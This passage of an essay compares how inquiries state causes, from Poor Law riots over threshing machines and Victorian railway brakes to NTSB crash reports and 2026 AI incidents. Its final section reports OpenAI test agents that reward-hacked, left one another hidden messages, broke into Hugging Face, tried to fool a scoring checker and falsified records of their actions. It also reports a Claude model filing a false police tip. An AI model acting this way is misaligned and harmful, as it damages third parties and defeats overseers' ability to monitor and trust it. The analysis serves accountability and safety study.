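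The missing machines also make the soil estimate too large. Suppose the list included only 36 machines in every 320, or about one in nine, on every kind of soil. Heavy soil would then have reduced the true number of machines by about 0.30 per parish, not 0.034. Dividing 0.218 by 0.30 gives about 0.7 riots per machine, which is much closer to the first estimate. One in nine is a rough guess, but the 6.4 figure clearly means riots per *recorded* machine.

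The totals are another reason for caution. The data contain about 600 recorded machines and 3,000 riots, but at 6.4 riots each, the machines would have caused more than 3,800. Correcting for missing machines doesn't change that total, because there would be nine times as many machines, each causing a ninth as many riots. At 0.39 riots each, the recorded machines would account for about 230 riots, or 8 percent, and the unrecorded ones would add to that.

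Chance could explain some of the excess. The margin of error around the estimate of 6.4 runs from about 3.2 to 9.5, and at 3.2 the machines would account for nearly two-thirds of the riots. Machines may also have done more harm in wheat country than elsewhere, in which case an estimate based on wheat soils would overstate their average effect.

Soil may still have affected riots by another route. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with heavy and light soil had similar populations, occupations and levels of earlier unrest. In their appendix, they also calculated that a direct effect would have to make up 74 to 78 percent of soil's total effect before the link between machines and riots lost statistical significance. These tests are strong but leave some gaps. The comparison of poor relief uses spending in 1803, so it doesn't cover the cuts of the 1820s. A poor wheat harvest could also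 have reduced winter threshing in wheat parishes, even where men did it all by hand.

The evidence that threshing machines caused riots is therefore good, but we cannot tell from it what share of the riots they caused. It also does not refute the commission's explanation, because Caprettini and Voth did not have the data to control for discontent with the poor laws or for Irish immigration. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire and said that someone will always throw a match, so the question is why the forest was dry.

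### Common land and nearby towns

Caprettini and Voth also divided the parishes into groups to see where machines went with the most riots.

| Parishes | Extra riots per recorded machine | Allowing for region |
|---|---|---|
| Far from a manufacturing centre | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Near a manufacturing centre | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| More common land enclosed | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Less common land enclosed | 0.22 | 0.16 |

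A labourer who lost his threshing work could look for other work in a manufacturing town if he lived near one. Distance from a town therefore seems to have been an amplifying condition, as enclosure was. But both findings come from ordinary regressions, so they share the weaknesses of the first estimate. The enclosure figures are also rough because they cover whole districts rather than single parishes.

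Majendie had found something similar at Saffron Walden in Essex, where landowners had begun letting small plots to labourers in 1830. When riots broke out in neighbouring parishes that November, the town's labourers helped the magistrates suppress them. After someone chalked a threat on the house of one of the scheme's main promoters, nearly 500 labourers offered to guard it. Majendie thought such plots offered "the most cheering prospect" of all remedies for poverty.

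But Saffron Walden also had no regular scale of allowances, so either difference might explain why it stayed quiet. The remedy did not work in the most disturbed parts of Sussex, where labourers refused plots because they feared losing their claim to relief.

### The unemployment figures the commission already had

The two-point gap in winter unemployment comes from Caprettini and Voth, who give 7.6 percent for parishes with machines and 5.5 percent for those without. These cannot be ordinary unemployment rates, because the study's table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8 percent. They are almost certainly differences between winter and summer unemployment, which averaged 5.5 percentage points.

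The data behind them come from the commission's own questionnaire. Question 5 asked how many farm labourers lived in the parish, and question 6 asked how many were generally out of work and how they lived in summer and in winter. For each season, Caprettini and Voth divided the number out of work by the number of labourers, which a clerk could have done in 1834. They were able to do this for both seasons in 574 parishes.

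The commission had no count of threshing machines. Bagshaw sorts the 53 questions into nine subjects, and machinery is not one of them. The commissioners therefore had half of the evidence they needed, and one more question would have given them the rest for the parishes that replied. They could then have compared parishes with and without machines using simple averages. They would still have needed to check whether the two groups differed in other ways, but they would have had a reason to investigate the machines.

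They might also have concluded that machines were only part of the problem. Two points means two extra men out of work per hundred labourers, and unemployment rose in winter even in parishes with no recorded machine. The true effect was probably larger, because some of those parishes had machines that nobody advertised and rioters had destroyed several hundred machines before the parishes replied. The unemployment figures might also have left out men who found work for two days a week. But population growth, bad harvests and the way parishes gave relief could also have contributed to unemployment.

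### Did poor relief cause the poverty?

For more than a century, most historians accepted the commission's main argument. *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (Blaug, 1963) summarises it as the claim that the old system of relief had demoralised workers, encouraged population growth, lowered wages and so created much of the poverty it was supposed to relieve. The part about wages is plausible in theory, because a farmer can offer a labourer less if the parish will top up his pay. Majendie found farmers near Northiam who dismissed their men and then took them back from the parish at reduced wages paid out of the poor-rate.

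The economist Mark Blaug thought the commissioners had confused cause and effect. A parish with too little winter work would have had low wages and many people claiming relief, whether or not relief did any harm. In *The Poor Law Report Reexamined* (1964), he concluded that the evidence did not show that relief had lowered wages or made farm workers less efficient. He saw relief mainly as a way of dealing with unemployment and very low pay in parts of the countryside that had fallen behind a growing economy.

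The commissioners had considered this possibility. They instructed their assistants to find out whether relief for able-bodied people had begun after a sudden fall in the demand for labour. An assistant who followed this instruction carefully might have discovered that a parish had started paying allowances because farmers had stopped hiring threshers.

Taylor (1969), in *The Mythology of the Old Poor Law*, praised Blaug for exposing the weakness of the commission's evidence but warned against accepting his whole case. Blaug had relied on five of the twelve volumes of evidence, the ones containing the answers to the questionnaires. This is a serious limitation, because those answers contain little about how individual farmers and overseers behaved. The assistants' reports contain much more, including the practices Majendie described around Northiam.

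The Act of 1834 offers a better test, because it sharply reduced relief. If allowances had been discouraging people from working, more of them should have looked for work afterwards. Clark and Page's *Welfare reform, 1834* used the large differences between parishes' rules before the reform to estimate what generous relief had cost society. According to an opinion article in Cherwell (2014), Gregory Clark found that the reform did not increase the supply of labour. This supports Blaug on the question that mattered most for policy, whether allowances discouraged work. The threat of the workhouse could deter labourers from claiming relief without creating any jobs for them in winter.

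Blaug's explanation would fit whether unemployment came from a growing population, from machines or from both, so it does not show that the threshing machine was to blame. The commission's mistake about relief and its failure to investigate machines are therefore separate faults.

### Later inquiries into farming

Later Victorian inquiries paid some attention to farm machinery, but they were usually trying to explain something else. The royal commissions on agriculture of 1879–82 and 1893–97 mainly asked why farmers and landowners were losing money, and concentrated on bad seasons, imports and falling prices. The Royal Commission on Labour of 1891–94 looked more closely at farm workers, and some of its assistant commissioners listed machinery among the reasons farms employed fewer of them. By then many labourers had left for the towns, and farmers in some districts were buying machines because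 they could not find enough men.

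## How accident boards state a cause

The Poor Law commissioners left threshing machines out of their questionnaire and had no second chance to ask about them after they reported. Railway inspectors could ask about what they had missed when they investigated the next accident. *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015), a short history by the present rail regulator, ORR, dates the first inspector to 1840. The Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railways, appointed him to examine new lines. Parliament gave inspectors formal powers to investigate train accidents in 1871. They published a cause for each accident and suggested improvements, but could not make railway companies adopt them.

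### Twelve years of asking for a brake

A continuous brake acts on carriages all along a train, and an automatic one also comes on by itself if the train separates. In August 1877 the Board of Trade told railway companies in a circular that there was no reason for further delay and urged them to decide on brakes at once. Over the next twelve years its inspectors repeatedly recommended automatic brakes in reports on what the MP Francis Channing, in June 1889, called "many hundred accidents".

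According to Hansard, the minister accepted Channing's facts as practically correct. On English lines, 18 percent of the rolling stock still had no continuous brake, and another 22 percent had brakes that did not meet the Board's conditions. In Scotland, 40 percent of vehicles had no continuous brake. The Great Northern Railway of Ireland used only a simple brake, which could not stop carriages that had come loose.

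Six days before Channing spoke, one of that company's trains had left Armagh with fifteen vehicles full of Sunday school children and other passengers. It stalled just short of the top of a long hill, and Elliott, the company's chief clerk on board, decided to take it on in two parts. Uncoupling the front five vehicles left only a hand brake and some stones to hold the other ten. The engine then rolled back slightly and bumped those ten, which ran a mile and a half down the hill into the next train. The Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, the inspector's report, put the deaths at 78 by early July.

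The inspector, General Hutchinson, gave the "immediate cause" as a hand brake that was not fully on, and held Elliott most responsible. He listed a weak engine, an inexperienced driver and the driver's overconfidence among the "less immediate causes". He also ran the counterfactual test with real trains. With an experienced driver, the same engine pulled a train of similar weight over the hill without difficulty. When he had the hand brake properly applied, it held the rear ten vehicles even after the engine bumped them.

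Hutchinson did not include the missing automatic brake among these causes. He mentioned it only when he turned from culpability to prevention, writing that an automatic brake would have prevented the collision "in all human probability". Discussing the brake separately made it look less important than it was. Elliott's mistake was specific to this accident, but any train without an automatic brake was vulnerable to a mistake of that kind. Someone investigating a single accident could easily look no further than Elliott's mistake, while inspectors who had investigated hundreds could see that the mistakes varied but the same device was missing.

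The minister had promised a bill if Hutchinson found that automatic brakes would have prevented the collision. Parliament rushed the Regulation of Railways Act through that summer, according to The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster*, although the railways had until then successfully argued for regulating themselves. The text in the Irish Statute Book let the Board of Trade order companies to fit continuous brakes and adopt the block system, which allows only one train at a time onto a stretch of line. (Hutchinson thought that the block system would have made the Armagh collision less severe, but not that it would have prevented it.)

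Twelve years of repeated recommendations, without compulsion, had put suitable brakes on perhaps 60 percent of English stock, and the companies might have fitted some of those anyway. It took a disaster for Parliament to make the brakes compulsory, but Parliament did not then need a new inquiry to find out what to require, because the inspectors had been telling it for years.

### How the NTSB works

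The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which some people want to copy for AI, is a similar standing body. Congress created it within the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully separate in 1974, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The department regulates transport, so an investigation may find fault with the department itself. The president nominates the board's five members for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them.

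Investigators need help from the companies involved, which hold much of the evidence and know how their equipment works. After the 2018 death in Tempe, Uber gave the NTSB company policies, staff memos and disciplinary records. Both Uber and Volvo, which made the car, simulated the crash. The danger is that a company will supply evidence that suits it. Volvo's simulations suggested that its own emergency brake, which Uber had switched off, might have prevented the death. That result is more convincing because a British laboratory, Thatcham Research, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

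Investigators can also help the companies they investigate. NTSB investigators told Uber about safety problems they had found, and Uber had changed much of its testing before the board adopted its final report.

Hutchinson wrote openly of his "grave charges" against Elliott. The NTSB, by contrast, does not assign fault or legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. These rules ought to make companies more willing to talk to investigators. But the board still has to state a probable cause, and if the statement begins with somebody's failure, most readers will take it as blame.

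The board's recommendations are advisory, as the Victorian inspectors' were. It has issued more than 15,700, and recipients carried out 82 percent of the roughly 13,000 it has closed. That is a good record, but it leaves out recommendations that are still open and does not show how long the others took.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

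The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. After each change it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that it would brake hard only if braking could still prevent the crash, which by then it could not.

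The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down and looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

The board arranged its causes in three levels.

| Place in the statement | Factor | What might have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The operator watched her phone instead of the road | She would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force |
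| Contributing | Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised operators badly and did too little about automation complacency | Volvo's emergency brake, left on, might have prevented the crash |
| Further contributing | The woman, impaired by drugs, crossed away from a crosswalk | She would not have been in the car's path |
| Further contributing | Arizona did too little to oversee testing | Uber might have had to keep a second person in the car |

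Automation complacency is the tendency to stop watching a machine closely because it rarely fails. The last entry in the table is the most speculative because it relies on guidance that Pennsylvania published four months after the crash. In that guidance, the state asked for either a second operator or extra training in tests above 25 mph. Uber was testing at up to 45 mph.

### Whom to put first

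Several of these factors pass the counterfactual test, so the test alone cannot explain the board's order, which mostly follows how close each factor was to the impact.

Putting the operator first among the causes is defensible. Uber had forbidden her to use a phone, but she streamed the video for the entire trip. Her main task was to watch the road, and she knew that pedestrians often crossed where they should not.

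But the NTSB's findings are a strong argument for starting with Uber. The board wrote that "humans are very poor at" monitoring an automated system for failures, and it called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do. It had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed hers. Uber also knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them doing so in less than a year. It fired nine and retrained the other nine.

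So Uber's decisions did harm by contributing to the operator's inattention. They don't fully explain it, because complacency explains a wandering gaze better than it explains watching a video. Still, the board gave her inattention too much weight. Its statement would have fitted the evidence better if it had begun with Uber's decision to rely on one unsupervised person, with the car's own emergency brake switched off.

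In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight because four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the plane. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory staff, and did not single out whoever left out the bolts.

Fortunately, the board did not base its recommendations on its ranking of causes, and addressed them to Uber, Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and an association of state motor-vehicle officials. By the time it reported, in November 2019, Uber had put a second person back in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking system switched on and installed cameras that detected when a driver looked away. Arizona, which the statement listed last, had not changed its testing rules, so other companies could still test there as Uber had.

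### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided as the airliner was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter crew had twice told the controller that they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it, an arrangement called visual separation. About twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter blocked those words by pressing a microphone button for 0.8 seconds.

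The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its probable cause with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and runs air traffic control, rather than with the helicopter crew, who were closest to the event. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not reviewed it regularly, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The board also blamed an air traffic system that relied too heavily on visual separation. It then cited the crew's failure to keep clear of the airplane, the overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to warn pilots about errors in their altimeters, before listing five contributing factors.

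This list is longer than the five causes the weavers' committee gave in 1835, and the investigation also produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations. But the list is much easier to use than the committee's.

The board ruled out several possible causes. Its analysis section, which the NTSB's chairwoman gave to Congress in Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, opens with fifteen findings that mostly clear factors such as the pilots' qualifications, fatigue, mechanical faults and the weather. The most useful finding rules out a staff shortage as the reason one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes. The tower had fewer controllers than its target, but enough people were on duty that night to split the two jobs, and the supervisor had not split them. Hiring more controllers might still be a good idea for other reasons.

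The board also explained how its causes were connected. The altimeter errors led the crew to fly above the route's maximum altitude, and combining the two jobs left one controller responsible for twelve aircraft about ninety seconds before the collision. Readers can dispute each of these links separately, which they could not do with "the increase of machinery" and "the competition that arose from low profits".

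Much of the evidence had existed for years. Airplanes and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. An FAA system for spotting dangerous events flagged 874 around the airport in three years, and the FAA's reviewers classed none of them as a near collision. After a near miss in the same place in 2013, a working group proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither, as Versprille (2026) reported in *NTSB Cites 'Systemic' Flaws in Deadly D.C. Mid-Air Collision*.

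Finally, each recommendation has a number and a recipient. The FAA received 33, the Army eight and other bodies the remaining nine. The list's main weakness is that it has no order of priority. Homendy has said that all fifty "must be implemented", which is of little help to an agency that cannot do everything at once. The NTSB can mark priorities by calling a recommendation urgent. In March 2025 it issued two urgent recommendations, asking the FAA to close part of the helicopter route whenever the conflicting runway was in use and to provide another route. The Secretary of Transportation acted immediately.

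### Fifty recommendations and one bill

The national changes have been slower, especially on a technology called ADS-B. The FAA already requires aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but not ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts and shows pilots what is near them. After two tour planes collided in Alaska, the NTSB asked the FAA in 2021 to require ADS-B In on air tour flights in crowded areas. In November 2024, about two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that it would not pursue further requirements. The NTSB later simulated that collision with ADS-B In on the airliner and found that the pilots would have received warnings 59 and 35 seconds before impact.

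The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but it failed in the House, where members introduced a rival bill, the ALERT Act. In a letter it released on 26 February, the NTSB (2026) said it could not support the ALERT Act, mainly because the bill would not require ADS-B In on every aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out. A month later the House committees revised the text. The NTSB said in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new version would require actions that, "when completed", would address its recommendations.

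The board could change its answer without changing its standards because it was checking the bill against a numbered list of its own recommendations, and it had published the two side by side. A member of Congress could still argue that an NTSB recommendation was too expensive, but could not easily pretend that a bill carried it out. By contrast, Muggeridge's report on the knitters had been much easier for both sides to quote.

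This settled what the bill contained, but Congress still had to pass it. The House passed the ALERT Act in April, and the two chambers then spent months trying to reconcile their bills. Homendy complained in July that "we are no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026). By then the FAA and the Army had agreed to close the helicopter route and suspend visual separation, so the danger at the collision site was much smaller.

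On 7 December 2026 the committees announced a compromise. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) describes a bill that requires ADS-B In and makes it harder for military aircraft to fly without broadcasting their position, as the helicopter had done. The deadline for the equipment is 2031, according to Blair's *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan safety deal following deadly 2025 DCA plane crash* (2026). Congress had not yet voted on the bill that day, and its leaders expected to attach it to a larger package, ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported. If it passes and airlines meet the deadline, the equipment will be in place ten years after the NTSB's narrower request of 2021, compared with the twelve years the Victorian inspectors waited for their Act.

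### What a crash has and a ruined trade lacks

The NTSB knew when, where and at what height the two aircraft collided, and who had died. It had voice recordings from the helicopter and position data for both aircraft. No inquiry into the weavers could have had similar evidence, because their pay fell over more than thirty years in hundreds of places. The MPs who debated it gave estimates of the number of people affected that differed by more than half a million.

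Accident investigators can also replay an event with one thing changed, as Hutchinson did on the hill at Armagh and Thatcham Research did with the Volvo. Nobody can replay Bolton without the power loom, so an investigator has to rely on comparisons, like the one between parishes with and without threshing machines. These comparisons require statistics collected before anyone knows they will be needed, which a recorder in one workshop would not supply.

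The contrast is only partial, because the 390 close encounters a month at Washington were also a gradual problem that showed up only in totals. The FAA had the data but did not use them to track the danger until after the collision.

Accidents killed 788 railway workers in Britain in 1874, about ten times as many people as died at Armagh, and 734 in 1887. ORR records that people at the time generally accepted such deaths as an inevitable part of running a railway. Inspectors had been able to investigate train accidents since 1871, but Parliament did not give them power to investigate accidents to staff until 1900.

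## Who investigated the AI agent incidents of 2026

AI had no accident investigation board in July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction.) OpenAI investigated the break-in itself and invited three outside researchers to study part of it. California then opened its own investigation and sued. The accounts agree on most of what happened, but each explains a different part of why it happened.

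### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could attack software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet, but some found a way to leave one another messages in a service that supplied them with software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

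Between 11 and 13 July the agents got into Hugging Face's working systems and copied some of its private code. They also reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July.

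OpenAI had received several warnings. It wrote in its technical report that agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and that an internal team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of the software service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

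### Who could see what

| Investigator | Evidence | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | its own systems, with some help from OpenAI | report out by 29 July | OpenAI held the agents' written reasoning |
| OpenAI | its servers, staff, transcripts and training runs | 37 days, from 20 July to 26 August | it was judging its own decisions |
| Wijk and colleagues | about 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, talks with nine researchers | six days on site | OpenAI set the dates and could redact the report |
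| California | OpenAI's answers to investigators | 47 days from subpoena to lawsuit | its complaint argues one side of a case |

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. According to The Decoder, before the three visited OpenAI, METR had proposed that outside investigators ask what motives lay behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the first part of that proposal. It listed seven questions about the agents' conduct and excluded training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation.

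OpenAI at first planned for the researchers' work to take two days. They began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, and soon received about 200 more. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a second visit, the researchers took a random sample of 100 messages and found that 15 concerned the attack. They could match only three of those 15 to a transcript they had, so they told OpenAI that they might be missing important events. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, after which the researchers' transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of message-board activity.

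The extra time changed what the investigators found. They did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. They had also at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that had given other agents hundreds of assignments. A report written after two days could easily have contained that mistake.

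OpenAI deserves credit for inviting Wijk and colleagues back and giving them more data, but they still depended on its invitation. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and their candour makes the report more believable, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

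### Rival explanations and links in a chain

OpenAI wrote that the agents' immediate aim was to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues thought most were trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they expected an automated checker to read their transcripts and reject those answers, and they hoped data on Hugging Face would help them fool it.

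The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven mentioned the scoring system and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records, so at least 86 mentioned both. The scoring system was the main reason for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions were the main reason for about 30 percent. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely.

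The difference still matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions would not have stopped an agent looking for the scoring system. The checker did not exist, and if the agents had known that, many could have submitted the answers they had already worked out. They would still have cheated, but they might have left Hugging Face alone.

Most of the other proposed causes form a single causal chain that starts with training. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating during training. For example, one agent that was asked to recreate a hidden program got access to the original, copied it and was rewarded for the result. OpenAI also found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as one training run went on. Rewards like these probably made the agents more likely to look for ways around difficult tasks.

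ExploitGym then gave the agents many tasks that they could not do properly. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of the difference may be due to time, because agents with hard tasks kept working, and agents that worked longer were more likely to find the board.

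Weak isolation let the agents find one another and reach the internet. The message board then let them divide the work and share what they discovered. OpenAI's decisions in June and July gave them time to do it. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

If any one of these links had been missing, the attack would probably have failed or been much smaller. Several causes therefore pass the counterfactual test, and assigning each a percentage of the blame would run into the same problem as dividing a labourer's losses between enclosure and the threshing machine. But some remedies would prevent more than others. Better isolation could stop agents whatever they were trying to do, so it resembles the automatic brake that the train at Armagh lacked. Better training would also help in ordinary work, where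 people give agents internet access on purpose.

The research model's own role is harder to judge. It powered about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. Without knowing how many agents ran on each model overall, we can't tell from those shares whether the research model was more prone to such behaviour. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but OpenAI redacted some of the figures.

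OpenAI and California disagree about whether the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI blamed a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California called the attack "entirely foreseeable". California has the better argument on this point, because by 7 July people at OpenAI had seen agents exchange messages, reach the internet without permission and take over an internal service. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. That explains why nobody put the evidence together, but poor communication inside a company does not make a danger unforeseeable. OpenAI could still reasonably say that nobody had foreseen an attack by hundreds of agents on another company.

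### How far to trust what an agent writes

A cockpit recorder captures what pilots say to one another. OpenAI's transcripts also include each agent's chain of thought, the text it wrote while working out its next step. Words such as "aim" and "belief" are shorthand here for patterns in what the agents wrote and did.

The agents' chains of thought are good evidence against an innocent misunderstanding. One agent wrote that the user had authorised it to attack only the test server, not Hugging Face. Another noted that the attack was outside the task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which should make the models less likely to disguise their reasoning.

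An agent's stated reason is more convincing when it predicts what the agent does. The agent that gave out hundreds of assignments hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. It sent others to look for a connection and seemed to lose interest when they found none. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have just run out of time.

An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence of why it had such aims. Many agents wrote that they wanted to help their "peers", sometimes to the detriment of their own task. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the models had learned in training to work with other agents in certain cases. That may explain why they wanted to help, but transcripts from July could not confirm it, and the agreement kept Wijk and colleagues from looking into training. Many agents had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them.

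The researchers also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two AI models in the attack, to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The researchers could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. As with the overseers' answers to the Poor Law commissioners, collecting more summaries from the same source would not cancel out a bias they all shared.

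At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained falsified records of actions. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests, and the agents did not appear to try to falsify their reasoning. Other readers have less evidence than the researchers did, because OpenAI allowed the published report to quote only thirty passages of the original reasoning. The rest are paraphrased.

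A better way to test a motive is to run the agents again with one thing changed, as General Hutchinson did with trains at Armagh. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because OpenAI had blocked access to the research model, even for its own researchers. OpenAI ran one such experiment and found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the test when they had the instructions and software used in its public products. This is evidence that the test conditions mattered, but if OpenAI used a different model, the result may not hold for the one that led the attack.

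### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. On 18 July, it had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form there saying it might have information about a killing, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

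Anthropic's decision to use live websites seems a more important cause of the tip than Claude's conduct, though headlines named Claude as the culprit. Claude did submit the tip, and a more careful model might have stopped at the form. But the task called for a model to act on real pages that nobody had chosen, so a false message to a stranger was a likely result. In a separate case, Claude's own conduct explains more, because it submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first.

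The police marked the tip as spam, which limited the harm but left them no reason to look into its source. Hugging Face could discover its own break-in, but in Philadelphia only the sender was likely to find out what had happened. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

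The delay needs its own explanation. An outsider would ask when someone at Anthropic first saw the tip, and what happened between then and 7 October. The delay came from poor monitoring if nobody saw the tip until late September, or from a decision not to call the police if somebody saw it in July. An outsider would also ask who approved the use of random live pages, and whether anyone had listed sites to avoid.

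Companies can search more of their own records than any visitor could in six days, but they find only what they search for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes monitors that searched transcripts of recent tests for models breaking out of their test environments. In tests that used Anthropic's own isolation tools, the monitors found no model that had broken out to reach outside systems it was not supposed to reach. A search like this would miss the Philadelphia tip, because a model already working on live webpages does not have to break out. The search also covered unreleased models, whereas Haiku 4.5 was already public.

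The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search for models that had reached the open internet. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it. One model then attacked a real company's website in four runs. This would have looked much like a deliberate attack to the company. Only the transcripts and the test's instructions could show that the model had been told its target was imaginary.

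All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. To judge how strongly this suggests a shared cause, an investigator would want to know how many of the website-attack tests that partner built. If it built most of them, we would expect most of the accidents to come from it anyway.

Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents in its October report as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was sensible because it would have prevented the false tip whether the model or the task's design was more to blame. But it would not stop someone from connecting a test to the internet by mistake.

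### What a court can settle

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation into OpenAI in September. He served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived people about its safety and put the public at risk. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged practices.

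According to Xinhua, the complaint from his investigation says that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of losing control. If the larger count is right, though, the break-in looks less like a rare accident.

A court can make people answer questions under oath. It could establish what the on-call staff knew on 27 June, who approved the restart on 7 July and whether OpenAI's public statements matched its records. The answers would be valuable because the agreement with METR and Redwood excluded these questions, and OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing its response to the early signs.

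But the court has to decide whether OpenAI broke the law, which is a narrower question than why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Bonta could prove deception by comparing OpenAI's promises with its internal records, without showing what caused the break-in. His public nuisance claim comes closer to addressing the cause, because he has to connect OpenAI's practices to a danger to the public, but neither side has to work out whether training or impossible tasks did more to cause the attack. If the two sides settle, the court might never make any findings.

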